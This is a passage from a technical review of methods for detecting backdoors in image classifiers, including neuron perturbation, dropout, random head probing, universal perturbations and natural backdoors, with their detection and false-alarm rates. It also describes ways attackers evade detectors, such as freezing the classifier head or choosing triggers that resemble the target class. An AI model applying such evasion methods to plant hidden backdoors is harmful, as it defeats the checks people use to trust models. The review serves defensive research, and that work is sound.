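The gaps in the table are wide, but the experiment doesn't show how often the test would flag a clean model, because it includes only five clean networks, one for each combination of architecture and data set. The other 35 networks are backdoored.

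Erichson and colleagues also looked at the curves for the clean and backdoored networks before choosing each noise level, and picked a point where the two differ greatly. The levels they chose range from 4 to 100. A defender has only one curve and doesn't know which kind of network it came from, so they would need clean networks of the same design to find a suitable σ. Even then, a clean model that was trained too briefly could look suspicious. In a clean ResNet-18, the score also rose with the noise early in training, and the rise flattened only as training went on.

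The study's evidence that errors concentrate on one label comes mainly from the three images in the four-class demonstration. The larger experiments would have allowed a simple count of the labels given to pure noise, but the published tables contain only the confidence scores.

### Disturbing the neurons

A tester who has the weights can leave the images alone and disturb the network instead. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, change how strongly each neuron responds. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer, h, by its weights, w, adds a bias, b, and passes the sum through a function f that usually turns negative values into zero. The disturbed neuron computes

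f( (1 + δ) · w·h + (1 + ξ) · b )

Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, which must lie between −ε and ε. Wu and Wang choose them by projected gradient descent to increase the network's loss on clean images as much as possible. The same changes apply to all images, unlike adversarial perturbations of images, which are usually chosen separately for each image.

Wu and Wang suggest that this activates neurons that normally respond only to the trigger. Suppose such a neuron has w·h = −0.5 on a clean image and a bias of 0.4. The sum is −0.1, so its output is zero. With an ε of 0.4, the search can change each term by up to 40%, raising w·h to −0.3 and the bias to 0.56. The sum is then 0.26, so the neuron activates without a trigger. If w·h and the bias are both negative, changes of up to 40% can't make their sum positive, so the neuron stays inactive unless changes in earlier layers alter its input.

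#### Which label the disturbed networks predict

The experiment used three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10: a clean one, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an input-aware backdoor, whose trigger varies with the image. Class 0 was the target label. The experiment measured how often each network predicted each class as ε grew, averaged over five searches with different random starting points.

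Both backdoored networks assigned the target label, class 0, to most of the images they misclassified, and their error rates were higher than the clean network's at every ε. The clean network's most common wrong label was class 3, but it predicted class 3 much less often than the backdoored networks predicted class 0.

Unequal class sizes could also explain this difference. Wu and Wang's BadNets attack relabelled 5% of the images from the nine other classes, which gave the target class 7,250 training images and every other class 4,750. The network might have predicted the most common label more often when its neurons were disturbed. To test this, Wu and Wang trained a second clean network on the same class sizes, using extra genuine pictures of the target class in place of the triggered ones. Its error rate was close to that of the first clean network, and it predicted the target class much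 less often than the backdoored network did.

They also disturbed a network with the SIG backdoor, which they planted by adding a sinusoidal signal to 80% of the target class's images without changing any labels. The classes stayed equal in size, yet most misclassified images still got the target label. Together, the two controls make it unlikely that class frequency alone explains the concentration. They also show that disturbing the neurons can concentrate errors strongly on the target label even after a clean-label attack, which gives no reason to expect extra errors on that label when the network is undisturbed.

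#### Evidence from removing the neurons

Wu and Wang used the disturbance to repair networks and did not propose it as a detector, so they report no detection or false-alarm rates. Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, searches for neurons whose removal keeps the network accurate and makes it less sensitive to the disturbance, then sets their weights to zero. With 500 clean images, it reduced the success rates of six attacks from 92.9–100% to 0.3–4.0% and lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points.

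In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons from the second convolutional layer lowered the attack success rate from 99.99% to 0.43%, while accuracy fell only from 99.34% to 99.04%. This supports Wu and Wang's explanation better than the label counts do, because removing the neurons that make a network fragile would not disable the backdoor if they had nothing to do with it. However, Wu and Wang think some sensitive neurons have no connection with the backdoor, and the clean network was also vulnerable to the disturbance.

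### Neuron noise as a detector

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same disturbance to test whole models. With neuron noise alone, the results varied a good deal from one search to the next, probably because each search starts at random. The method therefore also separates the features an image needs for its correct label from the rest.

The step uses a mask, m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every feature that enters the last layer. If g stands for the features, the search for m minimises

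loss(g·m) − loss(g·(1 − m)) + λ|m|

The mask should keep features that suffice for correct answers and leave out features that lead to wrong ones. The penalty λ|m| stops it from keeping every feature. BAN then runs clean images through the network with its neurons disturbed and passes only the left-out features to the last layer. If the resulting errors concentrate on one label, BAN flags the model and identifies that label as the target.

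Xu and colleagues trained 60 clean CIFAR-10 models and 60 backdoored models for each of five attacks, divided equally among three architectures. For detection, they used 500 clean images that were not in the training data.

| Models (60 of each kind) | Flagged by BAN | Flagged by *Neural Cleanse* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 59 | 56 |
| Blended | 55 | 59 |
| WaNet | 59 | 34 |
| Input-Aware | 59 | 0 |
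| BPP | 58 | 9 |

BAN caught 290 of the 300 backdoored models, or 96.7%. The published average of 97.22% also counts the clean models as successes. BAN's advantage over *Neural Cleanse* is largest for triggers that warp the image, reduce its colour levels or change from image to image, because these are hard to reconstruct as one small patch. BAN also tests all labels at once, which takes about 56 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network and 19 minutes for one with 200 classes and larger images.

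On two larger data sets, BAN flagged all 40 backdoored models and none of another 20 clean ones, bringing the total to 80 clean models without a false alarm. This is far better evidence than a single clean network, but it doesn't rule out a modest false-alarm rate. A test that wrongly flags 3.7% of clean models would flag none of 80 about 5% of the time.

The setting λ may matter more than these results suggest. In the example that Xu and colleagues use to choose it, the mask reached 96% of its maximum size when λ was 0.7 but only 7% when it was 0.8. They chose 0.75, in the middle of this drop, by looking at the size of the mask and not at which models had a backdoor. But a defender with another type of network would have to find the right value again, and a small error could leave the last layer with very different features.

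#### Share of images or share of errors

Xu and colleagues say that noise on ordinary neurons causes errors spread "evenly" across all classes. This conflicts with Wu and Wang's measurements, in which a clean network's predictions were skewed towards class 3.

Xu and colleagues publish only one label count, and it doesn't resolve the conflict. They applied BAN to two small fully connected networks and recorded how many of 5,000 images got the target label. The backdoored network assigned it to 3,607 images, or 72%, and the clean one to 419, or 8%. An even split would be 500, so the clean network was not biased towards that label. But its other 4,581 images could have been spread over the nine remaining labels or concentrated on one of them. Both networks were also poor classifiers to begin with, at 47% and 53% accuracy.

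BAN's good record with clean models doesn't rule out that their errors lean towards one label. Xu and colleagues found that the noise reduced accuracy in backdoored models and had little effect on clean ones. Suppose a clean network still labels 4,500 of 5,000 images correctly and gives the same wrong label to the other 500. If it also recognises all 500 images that belong to that class, the label gets 1,000 predictions. The label then accounts for all of the errors but only 20% of the predictions, which looks unremarkable next to 72%.

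A tester who looked only at the errors would flag this clean network, but one who measured the share of all images misclassified as a single label would not. That share combines two signs of a backdoor, the concentration of errors on one label and a large number of errors under a mild disturbance. Concentration alone may be much less reliable than the two signs together.

### Switching neurons off at random

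Dropout disturbs a network more crudely, by switching off random neurons each time an image passes through instead of searching for the most harmful ones. In *PSBD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) call it a prediction shift when turning on dropout changes an image's predicted label. They count which labels the shifted images receive.

In backdoored models, predictions for clean images often shifted from the correct label towards certain other labels, while predictions for images with the trigger shifted less. The difference may arise because the connection between trigger and target label is strong enough to survive the loss of some neurons, whereas recognising an ordinary object depends on many weaker cues.

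But in the clean model too, about 60% of the clean training images that changed label went to class 3, according to *PSBD*. That is a larger top-label share than most backdoored models showed under adversarial perturbations. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "neuron bias effect", in which neurons favour the features of certain classes. They report that training on poisoned data strengthens the shift of clean images, so the backdoor may affect how many images change label without causing them to concentrate on one.

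Their detector therefore does not use the dominant label. It measures how much an image's softmax values change when dropout is turned on, and flags training images whose values change unusually little, because those probably carry a trigger. This helps someone who wants to clean training data they have, but not a buyer who has only the finished model. The buyer could still count labels under dropout, but would need the same count for clean models to interpret a dominant label.

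### Random vectors in the last layers

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, a detector that uses no images. The paper divides a classifier into a backbone, which turns an image into features, and a head, the last layer or layers, which turns the features into scores. HTell feeds random vectors ("probes") straight into the head and examines which labels respond.

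The probes should cover roughly the values that real features take. HTell sends 32 images of random noise through the backbone to see the range of the resulting features. If a network's features are never negative, HTell usually draws the probes evenly between 0 and 1. If they can have either sign, it draws the probes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.

#### Two indicators

Let p(n, i) be the softmax value of label i for probe n, out of N probes. HTell uses one of two indicators for each label, depending on the architecture:

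average(i) = (1/N) Σ p(n, i)

norm(i) = √( Σ p(n, i)² )

Both sums run over all the probes. The norm gives more weight to strong responses. If a label gets 0.2 on each of 100 probes, its average is 0.2 and its norm is 2. If it gets 1.0 on 20 probes and 0 on the rest, its average is still 0.2, but its norm is about 4.5. A backdoor may respond only to probes that point in certain directions, and the norm helps reveal such a backdoor. HTell flags the model if the largest value exceeds a threshold, and takes the label with that value as the target.

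Random probes can show that a classifier favors one label even when photographs do not. In a single-layer head, a label's score is w·h + b. If every entry of h is random between 0 and 1, the average score is half the sum of the label's weights, plus its bias. If there are 512 features and the target label's weights are on average 0.01 larger than another label's, its score on a typical probe is higher by 0.5 × 512 × 0.01, or 2.56, which multiplies its odds against the other label by about 13. The same difference in weights would have much less effect on a photograph for which most features are close to zero.

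When the probes have a mean of zero, the weights contribute nothing to a label's score on average. The label with the largest weights, positive or negative, has the scores that vary most, so it wins more often than the others if the biases are equal.

HTell thus partly measures the weights of the last layer, which DFBScanner and other detectors inspect directly. The probes still seem worthwhile. On the same 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, HTell caught 99% of the backdoored models and flagged 1.7% of the clean ones, while a detector that looks only for an unusually large average weight caught 58% and flagged 16%.

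#### Results and false alarms

Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of probe, the indicator and the threshold for each architecture. They then tested HTell on another 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models across four data sets. It identified the backdoor and its target label in 99.03% of the backdoored models and flagged nine clean models, a false-alarm rate of 2.11%. Each test took about 13 milliseconds. This is the largest test described so far of whether errors concentrate on one label under any kind of disturbance, and the only one with enough clean models to estimate a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

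They also tried two simpler indicators. One is the share of probes for which a label had the highest score. This amounts to a top-label share computed on random vectors instead of misclassified images.

| Indicator | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probes that got the label | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| Strongest response to any probe | 83.7% | 13.0% |
| Average softmax value | 99.0% | 5.2% |
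| Norm of the softmax values | 98.5% | 2.1% |

Over the whole test, counting labels works nearly as well as using the softmax values. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, where the count detected 89% of the backdoored models, while the norm detected 97% and raised fewer false alarms.

The choice of probe has a larger effect. For PreactResNet-18, whose features can be negative, normally distributed probes caught 98% of the backdoored models and flagged 1% of the clean ones, while probes between 0 and 1 caught 57% and flagged 9%. For ResNet-18, probes between 0 and 1 worked better.

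HTell detected slightly fewer backdoored models at lower poisoning rates. In ResNets with patch triggers on CIFAR-10, it detected all 48 models at a poisoning rate of 10%, 46 at 5% and 43 at 1%. It also detected all 64 models in which the attacker planted the backdoor by editing weights, without any training data. Hong and colleagues had found no bias towards particular labels in backdoors planted without poisoning, so the result may depend on how the attacker edits the weights or on where the tester looks.

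Calibrating HTell requires both clean and backdoored networks of the same architecture, so a buyer with one model would struggle to do it. For inspectors with many models, Yu and colleagues instead ranked mixed collections of clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 models by their indicators. The average precision, which is 100% when every backdoored model ranks above every clean one, was between 91% and 100%. With a fixed threshold, only about a third of the models HTell flagged would have a backdoor if 1% of all models had one.

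#### When the head is clean

The basic version of HTell assumes a single target label. For backdoors that give each class a different target, and for clean-label attacks, Yu and colleagues compare the responses of all labels with the average responses of clean models. This version detected 693 of 700 backdoors with several targets and 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors. In the clean-label test, it also flagged three of 30 clean models. It detects unusual responses but does not identify a target label.

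An attacker who knows about the test can avoid it by training a clean network, freezing the weights of its head and then training only the backbone on poisoned data. HTell caught 11% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs, and the restriction lowered the models' accuracy by less than a point. When Yu and colleagues moved the probes to the last block of the backbone, whose weights the attacker had been free to change, detection rose to 92% and 89%. An attacker could presumably freeze that block too, with some further loss of accuracy.

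### Labels for unfamiliar inputs

Heavy noise, disturbed neurons, dropout and random probes all make the network's inputs or activations differ from those in training, and the tester then checks which label the network predicts most often. Adversarial perturbations make only a slight difference, since a perturbed photograph still looks like the original, while pure noise and random probes contain no object.

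A classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including noise. Training determines the labels only near the training examples, which are few compared with the size of the input space. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the training set has 50,000 images. Far from the training examples, the label depends on properties that training did not control directly, such as small differences in the weights and biases.

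A backdoor could plausibly give the target label more of this space. The attacker needs triggered images from every class to get that label, so the network has to assign it to inputs that otherwise have little in common. Yu and colleagues explain their results this way. An attacker who keeps the network accurate on clean images controls its behaviour only near those images, so a bias toward the target label can remain on other inputs.

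A random vector has no correct label, so no label the network assigns it is an error. Natural confusions between similar classes are a poor guide to how a clean model should label such vectors. Ordinary training does not push a network to divide the input space evenly among labels, so one label may cover much of it even without a backdoor.

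## Clean models whose errors fall on one label

Cats and dogs look alike, so image classifiers confuse them even without a backdoor. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which studies when to trust a classifier's predictions, gives a clean CIFAR-10 network's accuracy for each class. The figures imply 708 errors on the 10,000 test images. The most common were 67 dogs labelled "cat" and 66 cats labelled "dog". If the errors had been spread evenly over the 90 combinations of a true class and a wrong label, each combination would have had about eight.

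These two mistakes are probably enough to set off a test that expects errors to be spread evenly. With 708 errors in total, such a test would flag a label that received about 93. The eight classes other than cat and dog produced 441 errors. If "cat" and "dog" each received only a ninth of those, their totals would be about 116 and 115.

More accurate networks confuse cats and dogs less often, but this confusion can make up a larger share of their errors. *Using Wavelets to Analyze Similarities in Image-Classification Datasets* (2020) examined a CIFAR-10 network that made only 65 errors, 19 of them between cats and dogs. That is 29%, compared with 19% for the network in *ShiftGuard*. The problem also occurs with handwritten letters. In *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026), the baseline network confused I and L 344 times.

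When two classes resemble each other, a clean model usually mistakes each for the other, so errors tend to rise on both labels, whereas a backdoor with a single target label should raise them on only that one. This difference helps tell the two cases apart, but unequal training data can remove it.

### Rare classes and wrong labels

An exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a small network on 400 pictures each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks, then tests it on 150 pictures of each class. The table shows only the errors, and its last row totals them by label.

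| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted automobile | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 68 | 20 | 2 |
| Dog | 47 | – | 7 | 1 |
| Automobile | 9 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Truck | 21 | 13 | 103 | – |
| **Errors that got this label** | **77** | **86** | **130** | **5** |

Nobody tampered with the network, but 44% of its 298 errors fall on "automobile". Most of these errors are trucks. Trucks look like automobiles and were rare in the training data, so the network mislabeled these trucks as the more common class. It labeled an automobile as a truck only twice.

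Using the training frequencies as the reference doesn't remove this alarm. Automobiles made up 31% of the training pictures, so we would expect about 92 errors on that label, but there were 130. The frequencies help explain why "truck" gets so few errors, but not why "automobile" gets so many more than "cat" and "dog", which were just as common in training.

Wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect, because people also tend to mislabel pictures as a similar class. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) looked at CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. For 77–93% of the wrong labels, the closest other class was the true one. In the 100-class version, 35% of the wrong labels named a class from the same broader group, such as one kind of tree instead of another.

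Suppose annotators label a random tenth of all dogs "cat". A network trained on these labels should move a tenth of its softmax value for "dog" to "cat". A picture that would have scored 0.54 for "dog" and 0.46 for "cat" now scores about 0.49 and 0.51, so the prediction changes. Clear pictures of dogs still get the right label. The study counted wrong labels but did not measure the errors of networks trained on them, so this is only a calculation.

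Wrong labels in the tester's own images can also add false errors. If someone has labelled a dog "cat" and the network correctly predicts "dog", the tester counts an error on "dog". An accurate network makes so few real errors that these false ones could noticeably change the distribution of errors across labels.

### Testing one true class at a time

A tester can often find the source of a concentration by looking at the rows of the confusion matrix. Suppose a clean ten-class model makes 500 errors. Dogs account for 140 of them, and the model labels 90 of those dogs "cat" (64%, the same proportion as in *ShiftGuard*). The other nine classes produce 40 errors each, spread evenly over the wrong labels.

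The label "cat" then receives 90 errors from dogs and about 36 from the other eight classes, or about 126 in total. Under a uniform reference, the expected count is 50, and 69 would be enough to raise an alarm.

The tester next examines each true class separately. Of the 140 misclassified dogs, 90 are labelled "cat", far more than the 16 or so that an even spread would give. The other eight classes have 320 errors between them, of which 36 are labelled "cat", and this matches an even spread. A backdoor that pulled every class towards "cat" would have raised that number too, so only the errors on dogs remain suspicious.

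Finally, the tester runs clean models trained for the same task. Suppose that, on average, 120 of every 500 errors they make are wrong "cat" labels, and 85 of those 120 are for dogs.

| Test | Observed | Expected | Needed to stand out (approximate) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors on "cat", even spread | 126 | 50 | 69 | Yes |
| Errors on "cat" from classes other than dog, even spread | 36 | 36 | 52 | No |
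| Dogs labelled "cat", even spread | 90 | 16 | 30 | Yes |
| All errors on "cat", clean models | 126 | 120 | 146 | No |
| Dogs labelled "cat", clean models | 90 | 85 | 114 | No |

(The tests of dogs labelled "cat" allow for 90 comparisons, because the tester could have examined any combination of true class and wrong label.)

Both alarms disappear when we compare the suspect model with clean models. Sorting the errors by true class removes only the suspicion that the model mislabels inputs from every class as "cat". It can't distinguish a natural confusion from a backdoor that affects only dogs. If the clean models had labelled 45 dogs "cat" instead of 85, the suspect model's 90 would remain unexplained.

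Clean models of a different design might be enough to show which classes are likely to cause the most errors. *Class Interference of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compared four designs on CIFAR-10 and found that cats and dogs caused the most errors in all of them. The error rates varied more, with VGG19 mislabelling about 13% of cats and ResNet18 about 10%.

A defender who has no clean models could use people's mistakes as a rough guide to the errors a clean model would make. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) found that the confusion matrices of the three strongest networks it tested were close to that of humans, while those of the two weaker networks differed somewhat more.

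### Noisy and unfamiliar images

Disturbing a clean network can make a natural bias much stronger. Clean networks favoured class 3 ("cat" in CIFAR-10's standard numbering) under both the dropout in *PSBD* and Wu and Wang's neuron disturbance. Both results could be stronger versions of a confusion that clean networks already show on ordinary photographs. Cats' resemblance to dogs probably can't explain the 60% share under dropout by itself, but a network that has lost some of its features may also mistake other animals for cats.

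Poor images can also make a model look faulty. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* uses a model's disagreements with the labels of held-out images to estimate the share of training labels that are wrong. When the researchers added moderate noise to the held-out CIFAR-10 images, the estimate rose 13–19 percentage points above the true rate, although the training labels had not changed. A tester who uses blurred or noisy photographs should therefore run the clean reference models on the same photographs.

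Human mistakes may be a poor reference here. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) found that one network and a group of people made very similar confusions on colour photographs, but this agreement might not hold for noisy ones. Pure noise has no true class to confuse, yet clean networks sometimes respond to it with high confidence, as their titration scores showed.

### One perturbation for every image

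The clearest case of dominant labels in clean networks comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. Projected gradient descent usually computes a separate change for each image. They instead looked for a single change, v, that alters the predicted label of most images when added to all of them:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( label(x + v) ≠ label(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

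Here ξ limits the size of the change v, and 1 − δ is the share of images it should affect. The search starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. If the current v doesn't alter an image's label, the search finds the smallest addition to v that does, adds it, and shrinks the result if it exceeds the limit. It repeats this until v changes the labels of at least a 1 − δ share of the images.

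In a test of six clean networks on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a single perturbation changed between 78% and 94% of the predictions, depending on the network. The perturbation changed each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. It also worked on photographs that weren't used to find it. In another test, a universal perturbation changed 85% of one network's predictions, while a random change of the same overall length changed only 10%.

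For one of the networks, GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The arrows formed separate groups, and within each group most pointed to the same label. A few labels thus received most of the images, although the search for perturbations did not target any particular label.

They suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. *FG-UAP* (2022) found that, with its own universal perturbations, the most common label was the one the network gave to the perturbation alone. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) argues that the features of such a perturbation outweigh those of the photograph, and found that these perturbations make the network more certain of its answer at earlier layers. However, that study chose the target labels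 in advance. Its explanation also doesn't fully account for GoogLeNet, where one perturbation produced several dominant labels, so the photograph must still have had some influence.

These results limit what a tester can conclude from provoked errors. When Mu and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each image, a clean ten-class network spread its errors almost evenly across labels. When all images share one perturbation, clean networks can have dominant labels too. The two experiments used very different data sets, but it is clearly unsafe to judge errors from one kind of perturbation against a baseline from the other.

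### Detectors that use shared perturbations

Two detectors from 2020 nevertheless use shared perturbations to separate clean from backdoored models. Neither depends on finding a dominant label in the errors.

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, treat the perturbation as a fingerprint of the model. They expect a backdoor to alter the boundaries between classes, which determine what the perturbation looks like. For each model they compute perturbations under two different size limits, then train a neural network to recognise those that come from backdoored models. The network also receives the "attack difficulty" of each perturbation:

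γ = E / S

E is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and S is the share of images that the perturbation causes the model to mislabel. A backdoored model should be easier to fool and have a lower γ.

Cassandra correctly classified 92.5% of the models in a set of 200 road-sign classifiers from the TrojAI programme, and 92.0% in a set of 1,000. Half of the models in each set were backdoored. With a single perturbation, accuracy on the smaller set was 77.5%. It rose to 82.5% with the attack difficulty, to 90.0% with ten perturbations computed from different batches of images, and to 92.5% with both size limits.

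To find the target label, Zhang and colleagues compute a separate attack towards each label and look for one with an unusually low γ. This identified the target in 92–99% of models that they already knew were backdoored. The method looks for the label that is easiest to reach, which may not be the label that receives most errors from an untargeted perturbation.

Cassandra's main drawback is that it has to be trained on many clean and backdoored models. *Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a simple rule. Its detector takes a small batch of clean images and finds the smallest change that would move each one across the nearest decision boundary. It adds up the directions of these changes and scales the result to a fixed length, repeating this up to ten times. It then adds this shared perturbation to the remaining images and flags the model if it mislabels more than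 half of them.

The rule relies on the individual directions being more alike in backdoored models, so that a single direction works for more images. Edraki and colleagues tested it on three sets of more than 1,000 models each.

| Data set | Clean models that passed | Models caught, one target label | Models caught, different target for each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
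| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| MNIST | 80.2% | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The detector works very well on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it flags a fifth of the clean models. If 1% of MNIST models had a backdoor, fewer than 5% of the flagged models would have one. Accuracy was 85.0% and 83.4% on the two TrojAI sets that Cassandra also used, 73.0% on a later, more varied set, and 61.1% on models trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Edraki and colleagues attribute the last result partly to having only five images per class to compute the shared direction from.

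Whether a model passes the 50% rule also depends on the strength of the perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six clean ImageNet networks, and their perturbations changed at least 78% of each network's predictions. All six would almost certainly fail the rule at that strength. A defender would need clean models to find a strength at which such models pass.

Comparisons with other detectors call for caution because Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.0% for *Neural Cleanse* on a set of 1,000 TrojAI models, while Edraki and colleagues report 57.7% on the same set.

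### Natural backdoors

A clean model can also have what researchers call a natural backdoor, a small pattern that it responds to much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. Wang, Ding and colleagues explain in *Training with More Confidence* (2022) that a natural backdoor can arise when a strong pattern in the training data is associated with one label. The network learns the pattern as evidence for that label, and anyone who finds the pattern can add it to other images.

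Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, describe a clean ImageNet network that labelled 78% of hummingbirds "junco" when given a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird. In one clean TrojAI model, two classes of road sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A patch resembling one symbol was enough to make the model classify one sign as the other, and two trigger-search methods wrongly reported a backdoor.

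Up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that TrojAI set had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. The number of false alarms also depends on the largest trigger the search allows. At 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted triggers, one method could flag more than 400 of the clean models. Liu, Shen and colleagues add that detectors that disturb the inputs have the same problem, because similar classes are as sensitive to disturbance as classes with a backdoor.

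In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 clean models for many kinds of trigger and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The most effective patch they found for each of 20 CIFAR-10 networks succeeded 88% of the time on average. Slightly warping the image, as in the WaNet attack, succeeded only 32% of the time, and they conclude that this attack has no natural equivalent.

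They trace most natural backdoors to the training data. Triggers they built using three CIFAR-10 networks usually worked more than 70% of the time on five networks with different designs. Because clean models trained on the same data often share the weakness, comparing a suspect model with them could prevent some false alarms.

The total of 315 may overstate the danger. One type of trigger replaces half of the image with part of a picture from another class, and it succeeded almost every time, which Tao and colleagues call unsurprising. Their definition of a backdoor also requires that a person would still say the altered picture belongs to its original class, and it is doubtful that a person always would.

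### False alarm or useful warning

Liu, Shen and colleagues regard a flag on such a model as a false alarm. They argue that similar classes make natural backdoors unavoidable and that the people who trained the model are not to blame. In their view, users can keep the model and take precautions, but should reject one with a planted backdoor.

After another detector has found a trigger, EX-RAY tries to determine whether it comes from a backdoor or from ordinary features of the target class. It identifies the neurons that distinguish the original class from the suspected target class, then those that distinguish original images with the trigger from those without it. If the two groups overlap substantially, EX-RAY treats the trigger as ordinary features of the target class and dismisses the alarm. This removed 78–100% of the false alarms from one detector, but increased the number of missed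 backdoors by up to 30%. An attacker could exploit this by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

Tao and colleagues consider a natural backdoor as dangerous as a planted one, since an attacker can use either to make the model give a chosen label. Wang, Ding and colleagues also treat both as severe threats. In four types of clean network, natural triggers succeeded 54–88% of the time on average. On this view, a detector that flags a model with a natural backdoor has found a real weakness, even if nobody planted it.

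The two positions answer different questions and don't come from opposing camps, since all six researchers behind *EX-RAY* also worked on the study by Tao and colleagues. An investigator who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model should count a natural backdoor as a false alarm, but someone deciding whether to use the model at a border crossing has reason to care about both planted and natural backdoors. The risks still differ, because the attacker who planted a backdoor already knows its trigger, while Tao and colleagues assume that an attacker looking for a natural one has access to the model and some sample inputs.

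The distinction also affects which repairs work. Tao and colleagues found that removing neurons, which often disables planted backdoors, did little against natural ones. Retraining one CIFAR-10 network on images with natural patch triggers worked better, lowering the success rate of such patches from 95% to 27%, though accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%.

On either view, a dominant label in the error counts is weaker evidence of a backdoor than a trigger is, because it shows neither tampering nor a pattern that an attacker could use. The 90 dogs labelled "cat" in the example are a problem for the model's users, but they don't give an attacker a way to make the model label other dogs "cat".

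## Backdoors that leave no dominant label

A backdoored model can lack a dominant label. The test that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018 is suited to attacks that give every triggered input the same label, but many attackers want something else. Xiang and colleagues describe a backdoor as a list of class pairs (s, t), in which triggered inputs of class s get label t. With ten classes, a backdoor with one target label has nine pairs that share the same t, and other lists would produce different errors.

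We can work out those errors by assuming that the backdoor leaks slightly, so that a few clean images get the label the trigger would give them. Without any leakage, a backdoor leaves no trace in the ordinary errors.

### Every class to the next one

An all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own target label. The matrix below shows the errors of an invented network with four classes, whose backdoor makes it label A as B, B as C, C as D and D as A. The network mislabels 60 clean images of each class.

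| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Predicted D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | – | 40 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | – | 40 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 10 | – |
| **Errors that got this label** | **60** | **60** | **60** | **60** |

The top-label share is 25%, the lowest possible with four labels, so the totals look more even than those of most clean models. The backdoor shows up only in the rows. If a clean network spread its errors evenly, each wrong label would get about 20 of a row's 60 errors, and a given label would have about a one in seven million chance of getting 40 or more.

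Gu and colleagues planted this kind of backdoor in a digit classifier, which then labelled more than 99% of triggered digits as the next digit up. Its average error on clean digits was 0.03 percentage points lower than the clean network's, and no digit's error rate changed by more than 0.20 points. The backdoored network made about 48 errors on clean digits, roughly five per digit. If a digit had five errors, all five would have to have the same wrong label to stand out among the 90 combinations of digit and wrong label.

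Pooling the rows makes the test more sensitive. A tester who guessed the rule "next digit up" could add up the ten matching cells, and ten of the 48 errors would then be enough. Gu and colleagues do not report which labels the misclassified digits received, so it is unknown whether their network would have failed such a test.

However, an attacker can choose another rule. Suppose a network with ten classes makes 500 errors, 50 per class, and the backdoor causes five of the errors in each class. If the other errors spread evenly, about ten of each class's errors fall on its target, fewer than the 15 needed for one cell to stand out. Together, the ten cells hold about 100 errors, compared with 56 expected by chance. There are 1,334,961 ways to give each of the ten classes a different wrong label. Even if the tester tried them all and corrected for the number of attempts, a total of 100 would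 still be significant, with a corrected probability of about 0.7%.

This calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly across labels, which is not true of real classifiers. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, the best-fitting rule would probably send cats to "dog" and dogs to "cat", so the tester would again need clean models for comparison. Perturbing the images would produce many more errors per row, and Mu and colleagues report that these errors also tend to match the label mapping of all-to-all backdoors.

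Xiang and colleagues show that a detector that assumes a single target label can perform much worse when a backdoor has several. On CIFAR-10, *Neural Cleanse* caught 55% of backdoored networks with one target label but only 30% of those with a random all-to-all rule. It also flagged 40% of clean networks, a higher rate than for the all-to-all backdoors. On traffic signs, its detection rate fell from 85% with one target label to 35% with the all-to-all rule.

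Xiang and colleagues' detector, UMD, reconstructs a trigger for every pair of classes and checks whether the trigger for one pair also works on others, as it should if all the pairs share one real trigger. UMD caught 95% of the all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10 and all of them on traffic signs. When they left out the check across pairs and looked only for pairs with unusually small triggers, they flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, compared with one for the full method. Testing pairs instead of labels finds more kinds of backdoor, but there are many more pairs than labels, so a natural resemblance between two classes is more likely to cause a false alarm.

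### A single source class

A source-specific backdoor works only on triggered inputs from certain classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* calls it the representative alternative to the usual kind of backdoor and notes that most defences fail against it. In an experiment from *Demon in the Variant* (2019), altering 2.1% of the training data made the network assign the target label to 97% of triggered images from the source class, but it misclassified only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes.

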